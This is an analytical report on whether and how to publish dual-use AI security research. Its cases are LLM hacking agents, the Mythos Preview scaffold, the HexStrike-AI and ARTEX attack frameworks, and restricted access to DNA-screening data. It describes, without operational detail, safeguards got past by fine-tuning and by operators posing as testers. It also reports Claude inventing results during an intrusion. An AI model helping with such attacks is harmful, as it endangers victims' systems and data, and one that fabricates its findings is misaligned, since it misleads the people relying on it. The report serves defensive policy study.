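The usual argument for releasing attack code is that defenders need it more than attackers do. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* argues that malicious people will always find time to rebuild an attack, whereas researchers working on defenses are short of time. It recommends releasing code when appropriate, but advises anyone who thinks their code is too dangerous to release to consider whether they should publish the attack at all.

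That reply fits the Safety Gap Toolkit, because both of its techniques were already public and other researchers used parts of the release. The surge in modified models after November 2025 suggests that making known techniques easier to use can cause harm, but FAR.AI's toolkit is research software written for people with some experience training models.

Some researchers are more cautious even with a known method. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch that strengthens a model's refusals after fine-tuning. Because someone could reverse the same components to weaken refusals, its developers treat the files as controlled and prefer to release them in stages after a misuse review. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) presents a defense against abliteration. Its developers, whose position is closer to FAR.AI's, built a stronger attack to test the defense and judged that the defensive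 benefit outweighed the small addition to publicly known methods.

Releasing new knowledge is harder to justify, particularly if defenders can't act on it quickly. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *consider keeping your threat models private*, one contributor thought most discussion of AI threats could stay public but wanted more care with risks that were both undiscussed and far from obvious. The 2026 finding arguably met both conditions. Training a model on a stronger model's answers was already common, but it was not obvious that harmless answers would help so much with harmful tasks.

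FAR.AI's decision to release the toolkit is therefore better supported than the 2026 team's decision to publish its prompts. The 2026 team had good reason to publish its finding, because companies were relying on safeguards that the finding showed to be incomplete, and they might otherwise have learned this from an attacker. The prompts and setup mainly help people who want to repeat the training. Some are researchers checking a surprising claim, but the ethics statement doesn't explain why they couldn't have asked for the details privately.

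Other teams have disclosed their methods but withheld their exact prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026) names the general strategies that got past several companies' safeguards, all previously published, but withholds the exact wording because it would help attackers more than it would benefit research. Other researchers can request it. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) commits to releasing code and trained models but not the finished attack prompts, since anyone could use those without skill or computing power. By that standard, the 2026 fine-tuning team's prompts are less dangerous than they might seem, because a reader still has to train a model on the answers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, found that some teams release their code openly while others delay its release, and called for a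 more uniform norm without choosing one.

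## Agents that exploit software flaws: prompts withheld in 2024, method described in 2026

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could break into software through publicly known flaws. They withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request. Two years later, Anthropic outlined how it had got a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and exploit previously unknown flaws. It restricted access to the model.

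Both teams used a simple scaffold. How much either decision protected anyone depends on how much of the hacking ability came from the scaffold rather than the model.

### The Illinois experiment

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 flaws that were already public but that some computer owners had not yet fixed. The flaws were in websites, server software and programming packages, and the researchers recreated them on isolated machines. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them. Some of the same researchers had removed GPT-4's refusals by fine-tuning in 2023.

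The agent consisted of 91 lines of code and a 1,056-token prompt, probably less than two pages of text. It ran on a public agent framework and had ordinary tools, such as a web browser, web search and a command line.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers estimated the cost at $8.80 per success, compared with about $25 for a human expert. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, exploited none of the flaws with the same scaffold. GPT-4 exploited only one when it wasn't given the public description of each flaw.

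### What outsiders could not check

The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing. OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts, and they agreed to share the prompts only on request. According to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own*, OpenAI wanted to keep criminals from repeating the experiment. Daniel Kang, who led the group, told Axios that the work technically broke GPT-4's terms of service and could have got the team banned. He also said OpenAI had been responsive to the group's reports, and nothing suggests the company threatened anyone. Still, a team that depends on a company's model isn't in a strong position to refuse such a request.

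The paper therefore disclosed the general approach, the list of flaws and the size of the program. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) considered this too little to support the paper's conclusions. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, and the flaws' official database entries linked to them. The agent could search the web, so it might have looked up these exploits. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained.

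The researchers had interpreted GPT-4's sharp drop in success without the descriptions as a sign that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. But the result also fits Rohlf's explanation, because an agent that doesn't know which flaw it faces doesn't know which exploit to search for. A record of the pages the agent visited, or a second test with web search turned off, could have distinguished between the two explanations. The team could have published either one without releasing its prompts. According to the paper, OpenAI's request covered only the prompts, but the team didn't release its code or the agent's output either.

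Other experts had similar doubts. In an interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology said he saw language models as a co-pilot for hackers and wondered whether the agent had really worked without human intervention.

The Illinois team had faced the same problem with another group's work. It wrote in its paper that a Google DeepMind agent had done much worse at hacking, and that the reason was hard to establish because DeepMind had not released the details. The team guessed that the prompt made most of the difference. If so, the prompt it withheld was the part of its own method that other researchers most needed to see.

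Rohlf thought releasing everything would have put nobody at risk. He argued that defenders should assume criminals already have similar tools, and that secrecy mainly deprives "good actors" of information. He also worried that alarming results without data would encourage a false belief that AI models are dangerous for cybersecurity and need controls. His assumption about criminals is plausible for a 91-line program, though he offered no evidence for it. A good prompt can be reused on newer flaws that have no public exploit, so the age of the 15 test cases doesn't make the prompt harmless.

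The researchers don't seem to have answered Rohlf directly. Kang told Axios that many readers had taken the paper as a strong statement about what agents could already do, when the team was trying to show "the trends and capabilities". That is a more modest claim than the paper's title. Even if the agent copied public exploits, it did so cheaply and without help, which would be useful to a criminal who wanted to attack many systems that are slow to update. Rohlf accepted that the study showed GPT-4's value for automation.

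In June 2024, the group reported that several GPT-4 agents working together could exploit flaws without being given a description of them. One agent made the plan and assigned specialized tasks to others, according to IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024). The model was still GPT-4, so the improvement came from the scaffold.

Kang's group later helped create CVE-Bench, a public test with 40 vulnerable web applications. OpenAI has used 34 of them to test its models, without giving the models the source code or a description of the flaw. A benchmark like this consists mainly of targets and scoring rules, so outsiders can use it to check how well an agent performs without learning how to build the best one. That would have answered much of Rohlf's complaint in 2024.

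### What Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, described how the company had tested it. The researchers called their scaffold simple and said they had used it with earlier models too. It ran Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, on an isolated copy of the software, with a one-paragraph prompt that contained little more than the request. Many copies of the agent worked in parallel on different parts of the program, starting with the most promising, and another agent checked their reports.

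Anthropic disclosed the general approach and the gist of the prompts, which is slightly more than the Illinois paper disclosed. It did not release a program for running the whole process, but a reader could get most of one by installing Claude Code.

The company was much more careful about the flaws themselves. It said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99% of all the flaws it found were still unpatched. It described the unpatched flaws only in general terms. It published much more about patched flaws, including long technical walkthroughs of two Linux exploits, which it reasoned added no risk because the fixes were more than a year old.

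Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find some of its claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, it published cryptographic fingerprints of many of the documents it was withholding. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developer. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Before the release, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a fingerprint proves nothing about a document's contents, and the file could even be empty. But publishing the fingerprints does commit Anthropic to evidence that others can eventually inspect, a commitment the Illinois team never made.

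### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through a program called Project Glasswing. It wanted them to fix important software before other models became equally capable. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers might gain the advantage first if companies release such models carelessly.

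The model required surprisingly little skill to use. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. An outsider with the same access would need money but hardly any expertise. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

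Anthropic doesn't explain in the report why it was willing to describe the scaffold, but two statements suggest possible reasons. The company says it did not train the model specifically for hacking and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the danger comes from the model rather than the scaffold. Anthropic also advises defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start building scaffolds around existing models to prepare for stronger ones, which is easier if they know what worked for Anthropic.

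Safety may not have been Anthropic's only reason for restricting the model. The Financial Times reported that the company was also waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve more customers, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

### Different models in the same scaffold

If a scaffold supplied most of the ability, a weaker model in the same scaffold should do nearly as well. For writing exploits, it does far worse. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of known flaws in the browser Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. (The test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.)

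*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported similar results on two academic benchmarks. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. Both Claude models ran in Claude Code with the same prompts and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15.

The other benchmark, ExploitBench, gives every model the same scaffold and 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running arbitrary code, on 21 of them. No other model reached that level on any flaw with the same scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. A better scaffold therefore helped, but much less than a better model. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

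An outside assessment supports the company on this point. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, particularly in multi-step simulated attacks.

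### Weaker models with more help

The evidence is much more mixed for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organizations reported after Project Glasswing began. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

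Three security companies tried to repeat Anthropic's best-known discoveries with models that anyone could use. They concentrated on two flaws. One was fairly straightforward and let an attacker take over servers running the FreeBSD operating system. The other, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, was much subtler.

| Company | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
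|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The faulty piece of code, with context and hints | All eight models found it | One of eight explained it fully |
| Vidoc | The faulty file, in a scaffold that divided up the work | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in every run | Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | The faulty file, in Claude Code | No model found it | No model found it |

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, makes the strongest case for the scaffold, arguing that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". One of the models that spotted the FreeBSD flaw was the small version of gpt-oss, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort thinks many cheap models searching everywhere could find more flaws than a single expensive model that has to choose where to look.

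The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The models saw only the relevant code, and the OpenBSD prompt hinted at the type of mistake. After Fort published, a reader found that the small gpt-oss also reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort then tested six models on the corrected version three times each, and only the larger gpt-oss called it safe every time. A model that flags the fixed code as readily as the broken code hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. Fort reasonably took this as further proof that a good surrounding system is essential, but it also means that his experiment tested only the easiest part of the job.

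Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test. Its scaffold used a free, open-source coding agent and cost less than $30 per file. In every run, both models also found a third flaw, in software that checks security certificates. They had only partial success on two others. Vidoc still told the models which file to examine, whereas Anthropic's scaffold had to search whole programs.

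Semgrep's results come from *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, someone companies hire to break into their systems. They are hard to reconcile with Vidoc's, because Opus 4.6 found both flaws every time in Vidoc's scaffold and neither in Semgrep's. Vidoc had the model split each file into sections for separate agents to review, which may have helped. But Semgrep's models mostly failed even when told which function to look at, so the wording of the prompts or some other detail probably mattered too. This is good evidence that scaffolds can make a large difference in finding flaws, and that a short description of a scaffold may leave out whatever makes it work.

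AISLE has also found new flaws in software that Mythos Preview had already searched. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, ran Mythos Preview on their code and confirmed only one minor vulnerability. Fort says in a comment on the essay that AISLE's system then found six more. Fort also reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that it found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished there. These were new discoveries in real software, so they are more persuasive than the test with isolated code. But they don't show that AISLE would have found what Mythos Preview found, or how the two compare on an equal budget. Mythos Preview found far more in Firefox than in curl. Firefox's developers credited it with 271 of the 423 security bugs they fixed in April.

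All three companies sell security software, so they benefit if customers believe that a good system matters more than the latest model. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's work in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* and doubted that Mythos Preview was unique, reportedly advises the company.

None of these replications produced a working exploit. AISLE asked its models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible plans, but didn't test the plans. Vidoc didn't attempt the full attack. Their results therefore don't contradict the large gap that Anthropic and the academic benchmarks found in exploit writing.

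### How much a description gives away

Anthropic's description of its scaffold probably gave attackers little help. Most of the working parts were already in a public coding agent, and anyone who copied the rest would still have had to use a model that could rarely write an exploit. In May, the company went further and released the complete scaffold and test cases for SCONE-bench, which measures how well models can steal simulated money from financial programs on a blockchain. By then it was evidently willing to publish runnable code while restricting access to its strongest model.

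The prompts the Illinois team withheld in 2024 were not a strong barrier either. In the team's own tests, the same prompt and tools were useless with nine of the ten models, and the tenth was GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use. An attacker with GPT-4 needed only to write a competent prompt and a short program, and the paper disclosed which tools to include. Withholding the prompts may have forced attackers to do some trial and error, but it also left a famous result in doubt.

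An elaborate scaffold is a different matter, especially one that lets cheap models find flaws reliably. The companies that have built them keep the details private for commercial reasons, and this also keeps them from attackers. Publishing one in full could help people who can't get the best models. (Criminals have already taken an interest in ready-made attack frameworks that others released.)

Restricting a model works only until others catch up. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months. Anthropic itself began widening access to the successor model, Mythos 5, in August, when it added the model to a security product and planned to offer it through partners' defense tools, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A published scaffold keeps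 working as models improve, so anyone who gets a stronger model can run the scaffold with it immediately.

The attacker's task has also become easier since the Illinois study. GPT-4 needed a description of a flaw and may have needed a public exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes a programmer whose own agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the problem, before the public patch was available.

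## HexStrike-AI and other released attack frameworks: what criminals did with them

HexStrike-AI is a hacking framework that connects language models to more than 150 existing security tools. Its developer released it in 2025 for authorized security testing. Criminals began discussing it on underground forums almost immediately, but there is no public confirmation that any of them broke into a system with it. The FBI has, however, linked ARTEX, a similar framework released in 2026, to data thefts from organizations.

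An evaluator who published a complete hacking scaffold would be releasing much the same kind of runnable code as HexStrike-AI and ARTEX, though neither program was a capability evaluation. People who downloaded either one had to supply little more than a model and a target.

### How HexStrike-AI works

Security testers use many separate programs, for example to scan a network or look for known flaws. Choosing the right program, interpreting its output and deciding what to try next all take experience. HexStrike-AI leaves much of this work to a language model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, the user gives a broad instruction, and the software turns it into a sequence of steps suited to the target and runs the tools. The magazine describes HexStrike-AI as a tool for red teams, the people an organization asks to attack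 it as a real enemy would.

HexStrike-AI's developer built a layer that connects a model to existing tools. Check Point (2025), the security company that raised the alarm, called the software a "brain" directing more than 150 specialized AI agents, which makes it sound more novel than it was. In Check Point's own explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the "agents" are the tools. The Illinois team had connected GPT-4 to a few ordinary tools in much the same way in 2024.

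### The Citrix flaws of August 2025

On August 26, 2025, Citrix announced three flaws in NetScaler, a product that many organizations use to manage connections to their networks. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, gives the date in *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025).

On September 3, Check Point warned that within hours of HexStrike-AI's release, criminals had started posting about using it on recent flaws. Note's *Crims claim HexStrike AI penetration tool makes quick work of Citrix bugs* instead says the posts appeared within hours of the flaws' disclosure. Both can be right only if the tool came out at about the same time as Citrix announced the flaws. Either way, Check Point had seen the posts within eight days of Citrix's announcement.

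| Statement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals discussed using HexStrike-AI against the Citrix flaws | Check Point read the forum posts | Observed |
| They broke into Citrix systems with it | Forum users' word | Never confirmed |
| It cut the time for an attack from days to under 10 minutes | Forum users' word | Never confirmed |
| Somebody exploited one of the flaws in real attacks | Reports separate from the forum posts | Confirmed, but with no established link to HexStrike-AI |

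Check Point blurred these distinctions in its summary. In a single sentence, it said that forum posts showed criminals trying to use the tool and that attackers were leaving web shells (small programs that let an intruder return and run more commands) on the affected systems. A reader could easily conclude that HexStrike-AI had put them there. ThaiCERT went further and presented the break-ins as fact in its headline.

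Another security company, Anvilogic, reported that attackers had used the most serious of the three flaws to plant web shells, but they could have done that without HexStrike-AI. Check Point called the flaws "zero-days", which usually means attackers knew about a flaw before there was a fix. If the label is accurate, somebody may have been exploiting at least one of them before HexStrike-AI was involved.

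The ten-minute figure would matter if it were true, because an attacker who saved several days would have found many more open targets. Anvilogic cites counts in which the number of vulnerable NetScaler systems fell from nearly 28,000 to some thousands in about a week. Check Point attributed the ten-minute figure to the criminals and used the word "claim". People on criminal forums have reasons to boast, since a reputation helps them sell things, and it isn't clear what their ten minutes included.

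Check Point has its own reasons to find the story alarming, because it sells security products and it presented HexStrike-AI as an example of something one of its executives had recently written about, an AI "brain" behind the next generation of attacks. The more dramatic part of the story therefore needed a second source, but the news coverage mostly repeated Check Point. The forum posts themselves aren't doubtful on this account, since security companies routinely monitor such forums.

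### A state-backed group that built its own framework

In mid-September 2025, about two weeks after Check Point's warning, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

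The group used existing products and programs for nearly all the components. Claude Code was a commercial product, and the hacking tools were overwhelmingly standard open-source programs for security testing. The group connected them to the model through an open standard that many developers use for ordinary software. It built its own framework to divide an attack into small tasks, pass them to copies of Claude, and track progress over several days. Anthropic says this custom work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

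HexStrike-AI performs the same function, and using it could perhaps have saved the group some effort. But Anthropic describes the framework as the group's own and does not mention HexStrike-AI. A state-backed team with good programmers evidently didn't need a publicly released framework.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. They got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defenses. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

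Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its model is capable and that the company catches misuse. But it could observe that activity directly, which is a much better basis than Check Point had for the claims about HexStrike-AI. Anthropic's report describes the general approach without giving prompts or code.

### A general-purpose agent that failed

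In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a less successful attacker, a Chinese-speaking security researcher in Zhuhai. The attacker used Hermes Agent, an open-source, general-purpose framework for AI agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 could study the operation in unusual detail because the agent accidentally exposed the attacker's entire working folder on the internet.

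The attacker used an existing framework, an existing model and an open-source program for finding systems online. The framework came with instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, and the agent downloaded exploits that other people had published. The attacker added little, mainly a search script and two sets of instructions for the agent.

In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent first looked for systems running a program with a known flaw. It found one vulnerable version, but the target's settings blocked the attack. On its own initiative, the agent then surveyed ten families of products for a better option, chose another program with a serious flaw, and found 25,209 systems in China that ran it. It sampled about 100 of them and found three with vulnerable versions. None had the open form that the exploit required, so these attempts failed too.

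The same attacker did much better by hand, using conventional methods to steal data from three organizations and run commands on 11 servers belonging to others. Unit 42 counted attempts against more than 460 targets across both kinds of work, and all the confirmed break-ins came from the manual attacks.

Unit 42 still considers autonomous attacks of this kind viable and says the agent failed only narrowly, because systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is plausible, and the agent did choose its targets and change its plan without help. But many attacks fail because of the target's settings, and a human attacker had found ways into other systems in the same period. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which, like Check Point, sells protection against the threat it describes. Unit 42's evidence is more convincing than Check Point's, though, because it published results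 that show the agent performing poorly and recovered the logs behind them.

The attacker tried American products but relied on DeepSeek, which had few safeguards. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to this attacker. Once someone has downloaded an attack framework, its developer cannot refuse their requests or cut off their access.

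### ARTEX in 2026

ARTEX is the clearest case of a released framework that contributed to harm. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the developer put it on GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorized testing. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) dates the release to August. By August, attackers were using it against organizations around the world.

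ARTEX works much like HexStrike-AI. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and several agents carry out the steps. ARTEX includes no model of its own but can use many different ones. The attackers' installations that researchers examined most often used a family of cheap DeepSeek models, which produced no noticeable refusals when the user described the work as security testing.

The FBI reports that attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions stole personal information on about 67,000 people. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Another campaign compromised customers of a cloud backup service. The FBI alert originally said this had given access to accounts at more than 2,250 other organizations, but the version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins.

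The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the code on October 8. By then other people had made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition was available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared in the data after the developer removed the original code.

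Some of those panels belong to researchers and red teams, and the publicity about ARTEX may have attracted new users, so the count doesn't measure how many criminals use the framework. It does show that the framework kept spreading after the original was taken down, just as other people's copies of one account's modified models stayed in circulation after Hugging Face versions were deleted.

| Attacker | What the attacker borrowed | What the attacker built | Confirmed result |
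|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed group, 2025 | Claude Code and open-source testing tools | The framework connecting them | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Zhuhai attacker, 2026 | Hermes Agent, a DeepSeek model and public exploits | A search script and two sets of instructions | None by the agent; thefts from three organizations by hand |
| ARTEX users, 2026 | The complete attack framework and a model | Little was necessary beyond setting a goal | Data thefts, including records of about 67,000 people |

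The difference between the last two rows suggests that a specialized framework can help attackers more than a general one. The comparison is rough because it sets a single Hermes session against attacks by many ARTEX users on many organizations, and the FBI learns mostly about attacks that worked. ARTEX users may also have had newer models.

### More attacks, or new attackers?

On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a record number of software patches had come without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the increase extended across sectors as attackers delegated more work to machines.

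The NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) discusses what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, software originally developed for red teams. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were pairing these frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. ARTEX was the most prominent framework, and the NCSC named five others. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later work.

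The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing new. But the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned immediately from their mistakes and cost little to run at scale. The agency called this "an uplift in capability". An attacker who could already find a forgotten password on one company's server can now look for one at thousands of companies.

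The evidence that frameworks make attacks faster and more numerous is therefore fairly strong. It comes from agencies of two governments, which don't sell security products, and it is consistent with the three-hour intrusions. The rise can't all be attributed to the frameworks, because the cheap models they depend on were improving in the same months. Attackers had been able to get HexStrike-AI for a year before the NCSC noticed the increase, which suggests that the models of 2025 may have limited what such tools could do.

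The claim that released frameworks create new attackers is harder to establish. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. That is a reasonable inference from how the software works, but the campaigns described in the FBI's alert are clearer evidence of the attacks' scale than of the attackers' inexperience. The bureau added in its December notice that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

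Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the user's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

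Guru and colleagues think scaffolds will increasingly separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Their main example is the state-backed group from 2025, which got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 hacking techniques, which was more than the median account's 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The group stood out because its framework could combine the techniques into a complete operation.

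This is suggestive, but one group can't establish the general rule. The score also measures how worrying an account looked to Anthropic, not whether its attacks succeeded, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of these people already had a capable general-purpose scaffold, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Few used it for the difficult work inside a victim's network, and only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move from one compromised machine to others.

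By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. If Anthropic is right, the change comes largely from the models, and released frameworks contribute mostly by saving people the work of building their own.

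Skilled teams gain the least from such a release because they can build their own framework, as the state-backed group did. The people who gain the most are probably those who know enough to choose a target and use a stolen login but couldn't write software to coordinate a long attack. ARTEX gave them that software, which the state-backed group had to build itself. Complete beginners may also benefit, but there is little public evidence of this.

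### What defenders gain

Defenders can run the same frameworks against their own systems. A small organization that can't afford regular penetration tests might use one to find a forgotten account or an unprotected service before a criminal does. The weaknesses in the recent attacks were mostly of this kind, and the NCSC says good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. Some of the visible ARTEX panels belong to red teams, so at least part of its intended audience uses it.

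Neither Check Point nor the FBI counts the flaws that defenders found with HexStrike-AI or ARTEX, so the benefit to defenders can't be compared with the harm of the 67,000 stolen records. That benefit also depends on somebody fixing the flaws. An attacker needs only one weakness and can start immediately, while a defender may need permission to run the test and time to make repairs without breaking anything.

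Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected attacks to increase because automated defenses would struggle to keep up. His view weakens the common claim that releasing an attack tool helps both sides equally, at least for organizations that are slow to repair their systems.

Defenders also benefit from studying a public framework. The FBI could publish a list of the traces that ARTEX leaves, and organizations could search their records for them. Defenders can learn less about a private framework like the state-backed group's, because outsiders can't install it and watch what it does. Current frameworks are also easy to detect because they generate a lot of conspicuous traffic. But the FBI warns that an attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response, and the NCSC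 expects that future frameworks could be quieter if their developers prioritize stealth.

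## Giving the full method only to vetted readers and regulators

Several teams that withheld part of their method offered to share it on request. This leaves the decision to the authors, and the offer lapses when they change jobs or stop answering email. In October 2025, a group led by Microsoft announced a more durable arrangement for a study of biological design software. Anyone can read the paper in *Science*, but a nonprofit holds the most sensitive data and code and releases them only to applicants a committee has approved.

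Reporting standards and laws for AI models increasingly allow a similar split, in which the public gets a summary and a smaller group may see the details. This eases the conflict between letting people check a result and showing them how to draw out a dangerous capability, though it works much better for some methods than others.

### A weakness in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often failed to recognize them. The study was entirely computational, so it doesn't show that the redesigned proteins would work.

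The team handled the discovery much as software companies handle a new security hole. It told manufacturers and government officials in confidence, helped improve the screening software, and then published. Bruce Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft podcast that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team then tested many more proteins to see whether the fix worked generally. Deciding what to publish took by far the longest, between a year and a half and two years.

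The delay came partly from conflicting advice. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others urged restraint. The team submitted a manuscript without the most sensitive details and explained why it had left them out. When the journal's reviewers asked for some of those details anyway, the team responded with restricted access.

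### Who can get the withheld material

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material in three tiers. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, said on the podcast that the team sorted each item by asking whether publishing it would make it easier for someone to do harm than it already was with public tools.

| Tier | What it contains | What it would save an attacker |
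|---|---|---|
| First | The redesigned protein sequences | The work of setting up the design tools |
| Second | The sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software caught | That work, and the trial and error of testing them |
| Third | The code for the whole process | Most of the work of repeating the study on other proteins |

Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes not disclosing what they receive. Alexanian said the process focuses on reasons to exclude people and should admit most applicants with a legitimate purpose. Applicants not affiliated with a recognized institution can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

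Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently, but its announcement doesn't include the amount. The rules also provide for releasing material once the danger has passed and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes. None of the informal offers in the AI studies had comparable provisions.

IBBIS isn't entirely independent of the paper, because Alexanian co-wrote it. That probably helps the committee understand the material, but a critic of the paper might prefer to apply to someone with no stake in it.

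### What has happened since

IBBIS does not seem to have published how many people have applied, how many it has turned down, or how long a decision takes. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the process is as open as Alexanian hoped. It is also unclear whether anyone has used the restricted material to reproduce the study or to build better screening software.

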